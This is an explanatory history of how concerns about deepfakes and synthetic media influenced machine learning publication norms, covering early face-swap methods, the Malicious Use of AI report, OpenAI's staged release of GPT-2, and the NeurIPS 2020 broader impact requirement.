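# How fears about synthetic media shaped publication and release norms in machine learning

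## Deepfakes and the custom of open publication, 2017 to early 2019

Synthetic media are video, images, audio or text that machine learning has generated or altered. A deepfake is a synthetic video, image or recording in which a real person appears to do or say something they did not. Deepfakes became cheap to make around 2018, and some machine learning researchers began to doubt their field's previously unquestioned habit of publishing nearly everything.

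By 2020, doubts about open publication had changed practice in a few places. OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, released its text generator GPT-2 in stages. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, required each paper to include a broader impact statement on the work's possible good and bad effects on society. Several groups wrote guidance on when and how to publish risky research. People still disagree about whether these precedents helped or hindered later releases of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), or were aimed at the wrong harm. Judging how far deepfakes caused these changes starts with the technique and the publishing customs of the time.

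### How a face swap worked

The face swap of 2017 used a kind of neural network called an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it learns, until the rebuilt picture differs little from the original. *MesoNet* (Afchar, Nozick and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which each face was 64 pixels square in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, which the encoder compressed to 1,024.

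To swap two faces, the maker collects pictures of person A and person B and trains two autoencoders in parallel. The trick is that both use the same encoder, E, while each keeps its own decoder:

$$D_A(E(x_A)) \approx x_A, \qquad D_B(E(x_B)) \approx x_B$$

Because the encoder has to work for both people, its 1,024 numbers mostly carry what varies between pictures of either person: the angle of the head, the lighting, and the expression. Each decoder learns the permanent features of one person's face. After training, the maker runs a video frame of A through the shared encoder and then through B's decoder. The result, $D_B(E(x_A))$, is B's face with A's expression and lighting. A program blends it into the frame and moves on to the next one. According to Mirsky and Lee (2020), in *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes*, the Reddit user who published the original network also warped the training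 faces at random, which helped the network fit the new face onto heads of any shape.

The method had obvious flaws. A hand in front of the face could leave a blur or a doubled outline. The pictures were soft because a code of 1,024 numbers cannot hold fine detail, but with a larger code, A's own features leaked through and the result began to look like A again. Afchar and colleagues noted that each pair of faces also needed its own training, which took several days on conventional processors.

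Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, came from a separate line of research. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. A generator G turns random noise z into a picture. A discriminator D looks at a picture x and outputs the probability that it is real. Training pushes the discriminator to be right and the generator to make it wrong:

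$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

They proved that this game has its optimum where generated pictures follow the same distribution as real ones, so that the discriminator can do no better than give every picture a one-half probability of being real. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce a given picture, and blur adds little to its measured error. Training a GAN favours sharp detail because its pictures must be hard to distinguish from real ones, but the face it generates need not belong to anyone. The original Reddit network did not use a GAN; a later tool, FaceSwap-GAN, combined one with an autoencoder.

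### From laboratories to Reddit

Academics were making convincing fake video before the word deepfake existed. *Face2Face*, first presented in 2016 (Thies, Zollhöfer et al., 2020), let an actor in front of an ordinary webcam control the face of someone in a YouTube clip, live. It used no deep learning. It fitted a three-dimensional face model to both people, with separate parameters for identity and expression, then transferred the actor's expression to the target and filled in the mouth from other frames of the target's footage. Thies and colleagues wanted manipulation that was "virtually impossible to notice", and the uses they named were dubbing films and matching a speaker's face to a translator's words in video calls.

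A year later, for *Synthesizing Obama*, Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2017) trained a network on 17 hours of Barack Obama's weekly addresses. Given a recording of his voice, it produced matching mouth shapes, which they blended into other footage of him. They too had harmless uses in mind, such as saving bandwidth in video calls and letting deaf people lip-read over the telephone, but they had also thought about abuse. Steve Seitz said in the University of Washington's *Lip-syncing Obama* (2017) that the team "very consciously decided against" putting other people's words into someone's mouth, and used only words that Obama had actually spoken.

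That decision limited the demonstration, but readers could still work from the paper, which set out the method in detail, and from a list of the training videos that the team posted. In *Learning Lip Sync from Audio*, amtsai96, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, rebuilt the part that turns sound into mouth shapes. This is a small case of replication, another group's independent rebuilding of a model or result, which matters later because it limits what any one laboratory can hold back.

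The face swap came from outside the laboratory, and Afchar and colleagues pointed out that no academic publication had presented it. According to Timothy Anderson of Stanford University, a forum for pornographic videos with the faces of actresses such as Gal Gadot and Maisie Williams opened on Reddit on 2 November 2017. The technique took its name from the user who started it, "deepfakes". The first in-depth press report was Cole's *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked* (2017), published on 11 December by Motherboard, the technology section of Vice. Engadget's *Fake porn is the new fake news, and the internet isn't ready* (2018) recounted that "deepfakes" had worked with open-source libraries and with pictures and clips from Google, stock photo collections and YouTube. He therefore depended on what other people had published, although he published no paper himself.

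By the middle of January 2018, members of the forum had turned the script into FakeApp, a desktop program that required no programming knowledge. Its maker, who gave only the initial N, told The New York Times that March, in *Here Come the Fake Videos, Too*, that he had seen "brilliant tech that should be accessible to anyone", but he was dismayed by what the forum did with it. *How to identify if an online video is fake* (Tait, 2018) reports that Reddit and Pornhub banned the videos in February. The software remained in use after the bans, and FakeApp and the open-source program FaceSwap were both among the tools used to make the online videos collected for *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021).

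### What people feared in 2018

Deepfakes were already causing sexual harm through non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual images of a person, real or synthetic, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Celebrities were the first targets because so many pictures of them were online. By January 2019, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019) was describing ordinary women whose faces deepfake makers had taken from photographs on the web.

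Much of the wider alarm was about politics. In April 2018 BuzzFeed and the director Jordan Peele released a video, intended as a warning, in which Obama appeared to swear at his successor. *Deepfakes and Fake Media are Coming for our Memories* (Resnick, 2018) says they made it with FakeApp. By September it had more than 4.8 million views, according to Fortune's *How Faking Videos Became Easy* (2018). In a later paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Tim Hwang traced the national security community's fears to Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election. The community feared that machine learning would make the next campaign of that kind more effective. *Deep Fakes* (2019), by the law professors Chesney and Citron, treated the problem as a threat to privacy, democracy and national security. In September 2018 three members of the US House of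 Representatives, Adam Schiff, Stephanie Murphy and Carlos Curbelo, wrote to the Director of National Intelligence asking for an assessment of the threat, and in December Senator Ben Sasse introduced a bill to make malicious deepfakes a crime.

Hany Farid, who studies digital image forensics, said in The New Yorker's *In the Age of A.I., Is Seeing Still Believing?* that "the larger danger is plausible deniability." Once anyone can fake a recording, a politician caught on a real one can call it fake.

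Computer scientists mostly responded to deepfakes by building detectors. Afchar and colleagues trained a small network that correctly classified more than 98 per cent of face-swap videos and about 95 per cent of those made with Face2Face. PRI's *Artificial intelligence-based fake videos pose latest threat* (2018) reported that Siwei Lyu was trying to detect the faint changes in skin colour that come with a heartbeat. In the same article, the technologist Aviv Ovadya predicted that the makers of fakes would find a way around any such system. A GAN, after all, learns by beating a detector. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) later described the general problem that openness creates for defenders, which is that a detector becomes easier to circumvent as more people gain access to it.

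### What researchers published, and why

In 2018 a machine learning researcher with a new result would normally post a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. Many added the source code, and some added the trained weights. Goodfellow and colleagues had followed the custom in 2014, giving the address of all their code and settings in a footnote on the first page. An open-weight release, which lets anyone download the trained weights, cannot be undone, because anyone who has a copy can run the model, modify it and pass it on.

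Publication norms are a research community's shared expectations about what to publish, when, and with what precautions. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) observed in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that the norms in machine learning strongly favoured openness. Openness let researchers build on each other's work without waiting or asking, and let companies and scientists in other fields use the results. Other groups often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks, which both spread and tested it. People who withheld a result usually did so to protect intellectual property or to keep a rival from getting there first, so secrecy looked more like self-interest than caution. Many security researchers also argued that publishing the details of an attack is the best way to get stronger defences.

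Open publication also made capabilities available to people with less technical skill. Leibowicz and colleagues distinguished people who can do original research, people who can assemble tools from published research, and people who can only use a finished app, with each group depending on the one before it. Their example was pix2pix, an academic system that could turn the outline of a shoe into something like a photograph of one. In 2019, DeepNude, an app that "undressed" photographs of women, combined several such advances. The face-swapping script had become an app in about two months.

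### The Malicious Use report

Brundage and colleagues made the first prominent attempt to connect these worries with the way the field published. Their report had 26 authors, including three at OpenAI and others at Oxford, Cambridge and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, about nine months before the Reddit forum opened, so deepfakes cannot have prompted the inquiry. They appeared while the group was writing the report, which discusses them in one paragraph.

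"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" noted that GAN faces had gone from crude in 2014 to nearly indistinguishable from photographs in 2017. It expected fraudsters to use imitation voices to impersonate people, and fake videos to show heads of state making inflammatory remarks. It thought that recording and authentication still had an edge over forgery, but that high-quality fakes might eventually stop people from treating video as proof and make real evidence easier to deny. It also noted that propaganda does not need AI. Its paragraph on the Reddit videos treated them as an early sign of this decline in trust and as evidence that platforms could slow the spread of a technique by banning it, but did not discuss how the videos affected the women in them.

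They asked whether researchers should sometimes "abstain from or merely delay publishing" a finding for security reasons. They did not propose a rule, but they treated openness as a matter of degree. A developer can release a vague description of an achievement, pseudocode (a plain outline of the algorithm), or the full source code with trained models and tutorials. Each step toward fuller release lowers the skill and computing power that students and criminals alike need to reproduce the capability. Their example of something perhaps too risky to publish in full was software that copies a particular person's voice, which the company Lyrebird was about to sell as a service.

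They suggested several arrangements for study. Researchers might assess a paper's risks before publishing it, or share some results only with organisations that met agreed security standards. A developer might also keep the model on its own servers and let people use it from there, which they called central access and which is now usually called API (application programming interface) access. The developer can then limit how fast anyone uses the model and cut off those who break the terms. They also listed objections to central access. Outsiders might reconstruct a model by querying it enough times, honest researchers would be unable to examine how it works, and power would be concentrated in a few companies, which some workshop participants considered the greatest danger.

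They also wrote that the risk of misuse should not become an excuse for commercially motivated secrecy, and that anyone who restricted publication should give their reasons in public. Their proposals included delaying publication for safety, but not staged release, in which developers publish a family of models in steps, smallest first, with time to study each before releasing the next.

### Biology and computer security

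Computer security and biology, both older fields, had experience with dangerous papers. The custom in computer security is coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, the two agree on a period for repairing it, and the finder then publishes and gets the credit. Researchers often publish a proof of concept instead of a working attack. Restrictions on publication are much rarer in biology, and the arguments about them are fiercer. Late in 2011, a US government advisory board asked two journals to leave the methods out of papers on a bird flu virus that scientists had altered to spread between ferrets. The board changed its advice in 2012, and the journals published both papers. Brundage and colleagues thought the biologists' long public debate over such experiments was a healthy model.

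The practices of computer security and biology do not suit face-swapping software well. Delaying disclosure works in computer security because someone can use the time to fix the flaw, after which knowledge of it is of little use. A fake video exploits people's trust in what they see, which no company can patch, so the time would have to go into detectors, platform rules or public warnings. In biology, a reader with the full method still needs a laboratory and a pathogen, whereas face-swapping code ran on a home computer.

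Brundage and colleagues thought cryptography was a closer comparison, because it also consists of algorithms that run on ordinary machines and protect people as well as harm them. They cited governments' attempts to contain it with export controls mainly as a warning. They imagined institutions that would hold back a result until safeguards were ready, while its authors kept credit for being first. Machine learning had no such institution a year later, when OpenAI had to decide what to do with GPT-2.

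## How OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld most of it. Over the next nine months it published the rest in three more steps, along with a report on what it had learned. OpenAI did not announce a plan for a staged release in February, though people now remember the episode as one.

### The model

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words so far, it gives every possible next word a probability. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

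$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The program writes by drawing the next word, or often a fragment of a word, from these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. OpenAI trained the model only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It chose pages linked in Reddit posts that had received at least three points from other users, a rough sign that somebody had found the pages worth reading. The largest version had about 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT.

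OpenAI's February announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported that this training had produced skills the laboratory had not trained for. GPT-2 scored 70.7 per cent on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7 per cent, and people score above 92. GPT-2 could also translate and summarise a little, though much worse than specialised systems. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, recalled in *Import AI 375* (2024) that the staff were as interested in the trend of performance climbing with each increase in size as in the model itself, so they were also thinking about GPT-2's successors.

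GPT-2's writing was uneven. On familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half the samples were reasonable. The model did poorly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI's best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, reportedly took ten attempts. OpenAI had also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on Amazon reviews, after which it could write a review for a given star rating and type of product.

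### What OpenAI withheld in February

OpenAI published a technical paper, the smallest of four versions of the model, and the code for generating text with it. It kept back the weights of the larger versions, the training code and the dataset. It listed four malicious uses that it could imagine:

- producing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media
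- automating spam and phishing, which is fraud by deceptive message

The same page had a list of benefits, among them writing assistants and better speech recognition.

In its announcement, OpenAI argued that its results, together with earlier work on synthetic imagery, audio and video, implied that it was getting cheaper to fake content and run disinformation campaigns. It wrote that people would need to become more sceptical of text online, just as deepfakes called for more scepticism about images. In a footnote, it suggested that politicians consider penalties for misusing text generators, as some had proposed for deepfakes.

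These passages show that OpenAI saw GPT-2 as part of the same problem as deepfakes, but not that deepfakes caused the decision to withhold the model. OpenAI's stated reason was that people might use language models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", and none of the four misuses involves anyone's face or voice. Nearly a year earlier, OpenAI had also written in its charter, a public statement of its principles, that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing in future. Miles Brundage, one of the announcement's seven authors, was the lead author of "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", which had asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication. At most, the text supports the claim that deepfakes gave OpenAI a familiar comparison that made the danger easier to explain.

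OpenAI called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure gives people time to repair a flaw before it is made public, but nobody had a flaw to repair in this case. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. It thought that withholding the model would still limit how many organisations could do so at first, and would give the field more time to discuss the implications. It said it was not sure the decision was right.

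OpenAI declined to release the larger models and promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. It did not say that it would release them then or later, and the original announcement contained no sequence of sizes and no conditions for moving to the next one. OpenAI may privately have had more releases in mind.

The evidence behind the refusal was thin, consisting of the review generator and OpenAI staff's experience of the model. On the day of the announcement, Clark said in MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) that testers had quickly found it easy to generate "malicious-esque content". He predicted that the technology would be usable for propaganda in one or two years. Five years later, Clark thought OpenAI had named the right misuses but had not done enough experiments to justify each one. For instance, it had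 listed online impersonation without testing it. He also thought the misuses had arrived later than OpenAI expected, mostly with much better systems.

### "Too dangerous to release"

The phrase most often attached to GPT-2, "too dangerous to release," did not come from OpenAI. The word "dangerous" does not appear in the February announcement, either in the original text or in the part added in May.

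The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from the press. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists by email under an embargo and had let some of them try the full model. Their stories appeared on 14 February and over the following days. *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) was published by The Independent on 15 February. Its first sentence also attributed the judgement to the creators, but none of the OpenAI statements it quoted contains those words. The same is true of Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator*, whose headline continued "That's Too Dangerous to Release". Cockburn also reported that people were calling the software "deepfakes for text", so OpenAI's passing comparison had become a nickname within a day.

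The Next Web later reported that OpenAI said it was concerned about text generators in general and was not certain that GPT-2 was safe, but had not meant journalists to think it knew the model was dangerous. The article blamed much of the misunderstanding on the briefing, which had combined news about GPT-2 with an argument about the ethics of releasing such systems.

The headlines had some basis in what OpenAI said. Withholding the model because of "concerns about malicious applications" implied that release carried some danger, and OpenAI's staff gave reporters vivid examples. According to The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?*, David Luan, OpenAI's vice president of engineering, told Wired that someone with malicious intent could generate "high-quality fake news". But the headlines' paraphrase presented OpenAI's uncertainty as a finding, and it was still in use when the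 final model came out in November, as in The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

### From refusal to staged release

OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in early May, in an update to its February announcement. It released the second-smallest model with the update. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described staged release as a revision of OpenAI's stance.

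Later accounts described the whole release as staged, though that description is fair only from May onwards. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), published that November, said that OpenAI had chosen a staged release and begun it in February. In 2025, Brundage wrote on X that OpenAI had released the model incrementally, "with lessons shared at each step" (Fortune, 2025).

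The four steps were these:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters, corrected | Parameters, as first published | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| Early May | 355 million | 345 million | Samples from all four models, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | 762 million | First version of the report, a model-sharing agreement for others to adapt |
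| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

Sources give two sets of parameter counts for the GPT-2 models because OpenAI miscounted at first. In a note with its code that August, OpenAI said that the original counts "were wrong due to an error". The models had not changed. By the corrected counts, the February model was about 8 per cent of the size of the full model, the May model 23 per cent and the August model half.

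In the May update OpenAI also listed what it had considered before releasing the 355-million-parameter model:

- how easily various users could get coherent text out of each size
- how much of the work a person still had to do
- how likely other groups were to replicate and publish a similar model, and how soon
- evidence of actual use, with experts' inferences about uses that OpenAI could not see
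- proofs of concept, such as the review generator
- how strongly people wanted the model for beneficial purposes
- the views of experts and others with a stake in the decision

OpenAI did not assign weights to these factors or set a threshold that would have stopped a release. It judged that the new model carried more risk than the smallest one but much less than the largest, and that many others could already train a model as capable. It remained uncertain about some of the factors.

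OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model on 20 August with a follow-up post, *GPT-2* (2019). In the post, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model in a few months, although a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change this. This reversed the default from February, when OpenAI planned to keep the full model private unless it found reason to release it.

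The steps were roughly three months apart, though no rule set that interval. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, gives GPT-2 as its example of a staged release and notes that the method has no standard time frame. It adds that substantial research on a system's effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

### Partners and published samples

In May, OpenAI began giving selected outside researchers access to the models it had not released. By August it had four partners. Cornell University studied how readers respond to machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether statistical methods could still detect the model's output after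 fine-tuning.

Some partners received the model itself under a legal agreement, and some generated text through a secure interface. The year before, "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" had suggested both kinds of arrangement, sharing with trusted organisations and central access. Solaiman and colleagues published a summary of the agreement, under which the partner could use the model only for approved research, could not pass it on or use it commercially, and had to update OpenAI every four weeks. The partner had to submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher and get written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

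These terms let partners study the full model before its release, but they also gave OpenAI a say over publications that it would cite as evidence for its own decisions. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged other problems. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, and they concluded that no standard form would fit every case. Every additional partner made a leak more likely. Private sharing could also disadvantage researchers who lacked connections or computing power. One remedy they proposed was to vet researchers once and then give them access to several models on the same terms, as some genetics consortia do with their data.

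In May OpenAI gave everyone else samples of text generated by all four models, including the two still unreleased. It published about 250,000 samples for each model under each of two settings, or about two million in total. The program drew from the full range of possible next words in one setting and only from the *k* most probable in the other, called top-k truncation, which makes the text more predictable. Researchers could use the samples to look for biases or to train software to recognise the model's writing. The appeal of publishing samples while keeping the weights private was that researchers could not use them to make the model write something new.

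### What OpenAI concluded

To watch for misuse, OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and consulted security experts and defence and intelligence officials. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible abusers into three tiers: people with little skill, people with moderate programming ability who could build a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state agencies.

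Solaiman and colleagues found people on forums discussing how to misuse GPT-2 after the February headlines, but almost no action. The people discussing it showed little understanding of the technology, only a few announced plans to misuse it, and the discussion had declined by the middle of May. Programmers had built bots that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and to the chat service Discord, but the researchers saw little immediate risk of anyone turning them into a complete malicious product. In November OpenAI summarised this as "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

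This finding is good evidence about amateurs, who tend to talk in public, but weak evidence about the top tier of states and sophisticated criminals. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out work by these groups, which were the most likely to have the means and motive, and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting them. They knew that several governments had experimented with language models. They also did not expect the amateurs to stay harmless. They thought that a simple interface for generating text in bulk could do for synthetic text what the deepfake app had done for face-swapping, but they could not predict when someone would build such an interface.

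The partners had shown that misuse was possible. The Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and each version produced propaganda for the ideology it was trained on. OpenAI reported this in the same post that announced the full model's release.

In August, OpenAI had said that evidence of people finding GPT-2's text convincing made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November, similar evidence became part of its case for releasing the largest model, because Cornell's survey found that model's text only marginally more credible than text from the model already available. This reasoning is sound for any single step, but each release makes the next easier to justify, and a series of small increases can lead to a model that nobody would have agreed to publish at the start. With GPT-2, the lack of visible misuse after each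 step gave some protection against this.

When OpenAI published its August follow-up, nobody had publicly released a language model of GPT-2's full size, although OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. The February decision had relied on such models being scarce, but by November other developers had made larger ones available. OpenAI finished the sequence anyway, largely to set a precedent. It said it wanted to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

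Solaiman and colleagues made three recommendations about process. Developers needed better frameworks for weighing the benefits of publication against its risks, which had proved hard to do in advance. They also needed legal and technical means of sharing unreleased models with outside analysts. Finally, laboratories needed to talk to one another before publishing. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 without knowing whether other laboratories were about to publish something similar, and it was later largely unable to find out how far the replications had got. The value of withholding a model depends heavily on that information. In June, OpenAI began a project on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation of companies and research groups.

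### What other developers did in 2019

Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-source language software, was among the first to face a similar choice. In May it released a conversational program based on GPT-2 but kept its large model private. It also published a discussion of the ethics that explained what chatbots cannot do. That summer AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released its text generator only in a size that OpenAI had already made public. The largest versions of Grover, a generator of fake news articles, were also held back at first.

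Salesforce, the business software company, released its CTRL model in full in September 2019. The model had 1.63 billion parameters, slightly more than the full GPT-2, and let users steer the text with codes for subject and style. *CTRL* (2019) argued that openness and replicability are central to science, and that voluntary moratoriums had a poor record with technologies that have many uses. Before the release, experts at the Partnership on AI reviewed it and the Salesforce team worked through scenarios of malicious use. The team published the model with a code of conduct, which they acknowledged had no legal force, and an email address where users could report what they were doing with it. These measures could not stop a determined abuser from downloading the weights, but they showed that a laboratory could examine the risks of a release in advance without withholding anything.

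Microsoft took a middle course that November with DialoGPT, a conversational model built on GPT-2's design. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) described training it on 147 million Reddit exchanges. They released the trained model and the training software but withheld the code that generates replies, "owing to occasional toxic outputs", and instead offered a filtered, invitation-only demonstration. A competent programmer could write the missing code, so the restriction mainly affected casual users. Whereas OpenAI worried about malicious use, Microsoft's researchers were concerned about what the program might say to an ordinary person.

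## The broader impact statements required by NeurIPS in 2020

In 2019 OpenAI, Salesforce and Microsoft each decided for itself how to handle the risks of a text generator. In February 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) announced that all papers submitted that year had to include a broader impact statement. The rule applied only to what researchers wrote and did not restrict the code or weights they released.

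### The proposal of 2018

The idea goes back to the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society of computer scientists. In *It's Time to Do Something*, first posted on the academy's blog in March 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained that computer scientists advertised the benefits of their inventions and ignored the harm. They compared this to doctors writing about a treatment without mentioning its side effects.

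Hecht and colleagues wanted peer reviewers, who already decide which papers and grant proposals succeed, to insist that authors "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Authors would have to do more than mention these impacts in passing, and would have to support their claims with references. Reviewers would reject papers that misrepresented their effects. As a first test of what was reasonable, Hecht and colleagues suggested that authors should address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. They encouraged reviewers to start with the next paper they reviewed.

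The proposal also covered research that would do more harm than good. Under it, researchers should first propose technologies or policies that could reduce the harm. If they had none to propose, reviewers should be very critical of a request for public money, but conferences should still publish the paper if it was open about the harm. Universities would later count a pattern of harmful projects against a researcher when deciding on hiring or promotion. Unlike "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", the proposal did not discuss delaying publication.

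### How much deepfakes had to do with it

Hecht and colleagues named deepfakes among the products that researchers praised too uncritically. They cited an early article by Chesney and Citron to warn that generated audio and video might threaten democracy. They wanted papers on generative models to discuss harm to democratic debate and privacy, and cited a news story about Reddit's ban on the face-swapping forum for the harm to privacy.

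Deepfakes were still a small part of their case. They also listed job losses from automation, low pay for online piecework, road deaths caused by mobile phones, and the loss of privacy. Their seven worked examples of how researchers might follow the proposal covered topics such as the energy use of blockchains and the effect of home-care robots on employment, but none was about synthetic media. The academy's members had agreed at their first meeting in June 2017, five months before the Reddit forum opened, that their field must do more about its harms.

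Deepfakes are even harder to find in the conference's own documents. The NeurIPS (2020) call for papers required a statement of each work's potential broader impact, but that clause did not single out any technology. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) quotes the organisers' announcement, which urged researchers to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as beneficial products. Nefarious uses include deepfakes, but also many applications of face recognition. According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020), the organisers of the 2019 conference had suggested that authors might soon have to report the carbon footprint of their models, but the 2020 call did not include that requirement.

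The best evidence linking the requirement to synthetic media concerns text. Deborah Raji of the AI Now Institute at New York University told VentureBeat that the requirement might be a response to ethically questionable papers, citing as an example an algorithm for generating comments that could spread misinformation. Quartz's *Computer scientists will enforce rules for AI ethics* described a similar system, built by Microsoft and researchers at Beihang University to write fake comments on news stories. However, Raji was speaking as an outsider, and the organisers did not confirm her explanation. Quartz also mentioned a Harrisburg University tool for predicting criminality from a person's face, but the university announced it in May 2020, after NeurIPS had published its call.

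Most other accounts gave more weight to bias, policing and surveillance. *The battle for ethical AI*, a report on the 2019 conference reposted by the Dukakis Institute, cited predictive policing and face recognition among the controversies that had turned attention to ethics. NeurIPS (2020) described the new requirement, in a workshop description, as part of a wider reckoning with AI's part in "perpetuating injustice". Joe Redmon, who had created a widely used object-detection system, said in the debate over the rule that he had given up computer vision research because of its possible dangers. He thought almost no face recognition research would get published if people took its broader impact seriously.

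Some observers did include synthetic media among their concerns about AI. The Center for Genetics and Society reposted a December 2020 news report that mentioned deepfakes alongside police mistakes with face recognition. PCMA, an association for event organisers, identified four kinds of concern in a New Yorker article on unethical AI research: surveillance tools, systems that sort people into categories such as gender, automated weapons, and tools for faking news, voices or images. This evidence suggests that deepfakes gave the 2018 proposal a vivid example and added to the general unease about AI in 2020, but NeurIPS would probably have introduced the requirement without them.

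### From submission to ethics review

The organisers at first planned to include the statements only in the final versions of accepted papers. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, told VentureBeat that this would protect authors' anonymity during review. The organisers later changed the plan, and NeurIPS (2020) told authors, in answers to their questions, to include the section in the version reviewers would read.

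The statement went on extra pages outside the eight-page limit. NeurIPS suggested phrases for introducing positive effects, negative effects and the consequences of system failure. Authors whose work was very theoretical, or too general to have a foreseeable application, could write that the discussion was not applicable. For further guidance, NeurIPS referred authors to the proposal by Hecht and colleagues, advice from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and an earlier paper with a similar discussion.

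Reviewers then judged whether the statement was adequate, answering yes, no or partially, and separately flagged any submission that raised ethical concerns. NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) gave as examples methods, data or applications that "create or reinforce unfair bias" or "have a primary purpose of harm or injury". A paper on face-swapping for film dubbing would not obviously have met either description, because its stated purpose would be harmless. Reviewers had to keep the flag separate from their overall score. If the area chair, who supervised the reviews of a group of papers, shared the concern, the submission could go to specialists.

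The specialists were an ethics advisor, Iason Gabriel of the AI company DeepMind, and a pool of 22 reviewers with expertise in fields such as AI policy and fairness. They assessed only papers that had received strong technical reviews as well as a flag. Thirteen papers met both conditions. The chairs' account, which Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021) quoted, gives the results:

- The conference rejected four papers on ethical grounds, after the original reviewers, the area chairs and the programme chairs had also considered them.
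- It accepted seven on conditions. Some authors had to discuss risks and remedies more clearly in their impact statements, and others had to make changes such as removing problematic datasets.
- The remaining two presumably went through without conditions.

NeurIPS received more than 9,400 full submissions that year, so the ethics reviewers saw about one in 700. The chairs do not identify the thirteen papers in their account, so readers cannot tell from it whether any involved synthetic media.

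Authors had reason to be confused about how impact statements could affect acceptance. NeurIPS had told them that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but the call for papers also allowed rejection on ethical grounds. The two rules are compatible, since a poor statement can accompany harmless research, but some of the seven conditional acceptances depended on a better statement. The writer of Computational Complexity, a blog on theoretical computer science, accepted that there might be good reasons for the four rejections, such as breaches of professional ethics, but saw a "fine line" between these and rejecting papers for asking unwelcome questions. In its guidelines for the following year, NeurIPS (2021) acknowledged that it had previously lacked public guidance on which practices or outcomes counted as ethically relevant.

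Prunkl and colleagues compared the NeurIPS requirement with older kinds of oversight. University ethics boards examine a study before it begins and mainly protect its participants. Funding bodies also ask about impact early, but their forms encourage applicants to dwell on benefits. NeurIPS asked almost all its authors about harms as well as benefits, but only after they had finished the research.

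Reviewing work at that stage can leave a conference with few good choices. In 2015 the organisers of SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference, received a paper whose authors had measured internet censorship through thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge or consent. After a long debate, the organisers published it with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy.

### What authors wrote

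*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), the largest study, covered all the accepted papers. It extracted the statements from 1,898 papers and linked them to the authors' subjects, institutions and countries. The statements had an average length of 169 words and a median of 138. The shortest were just "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, had 4,337 words.

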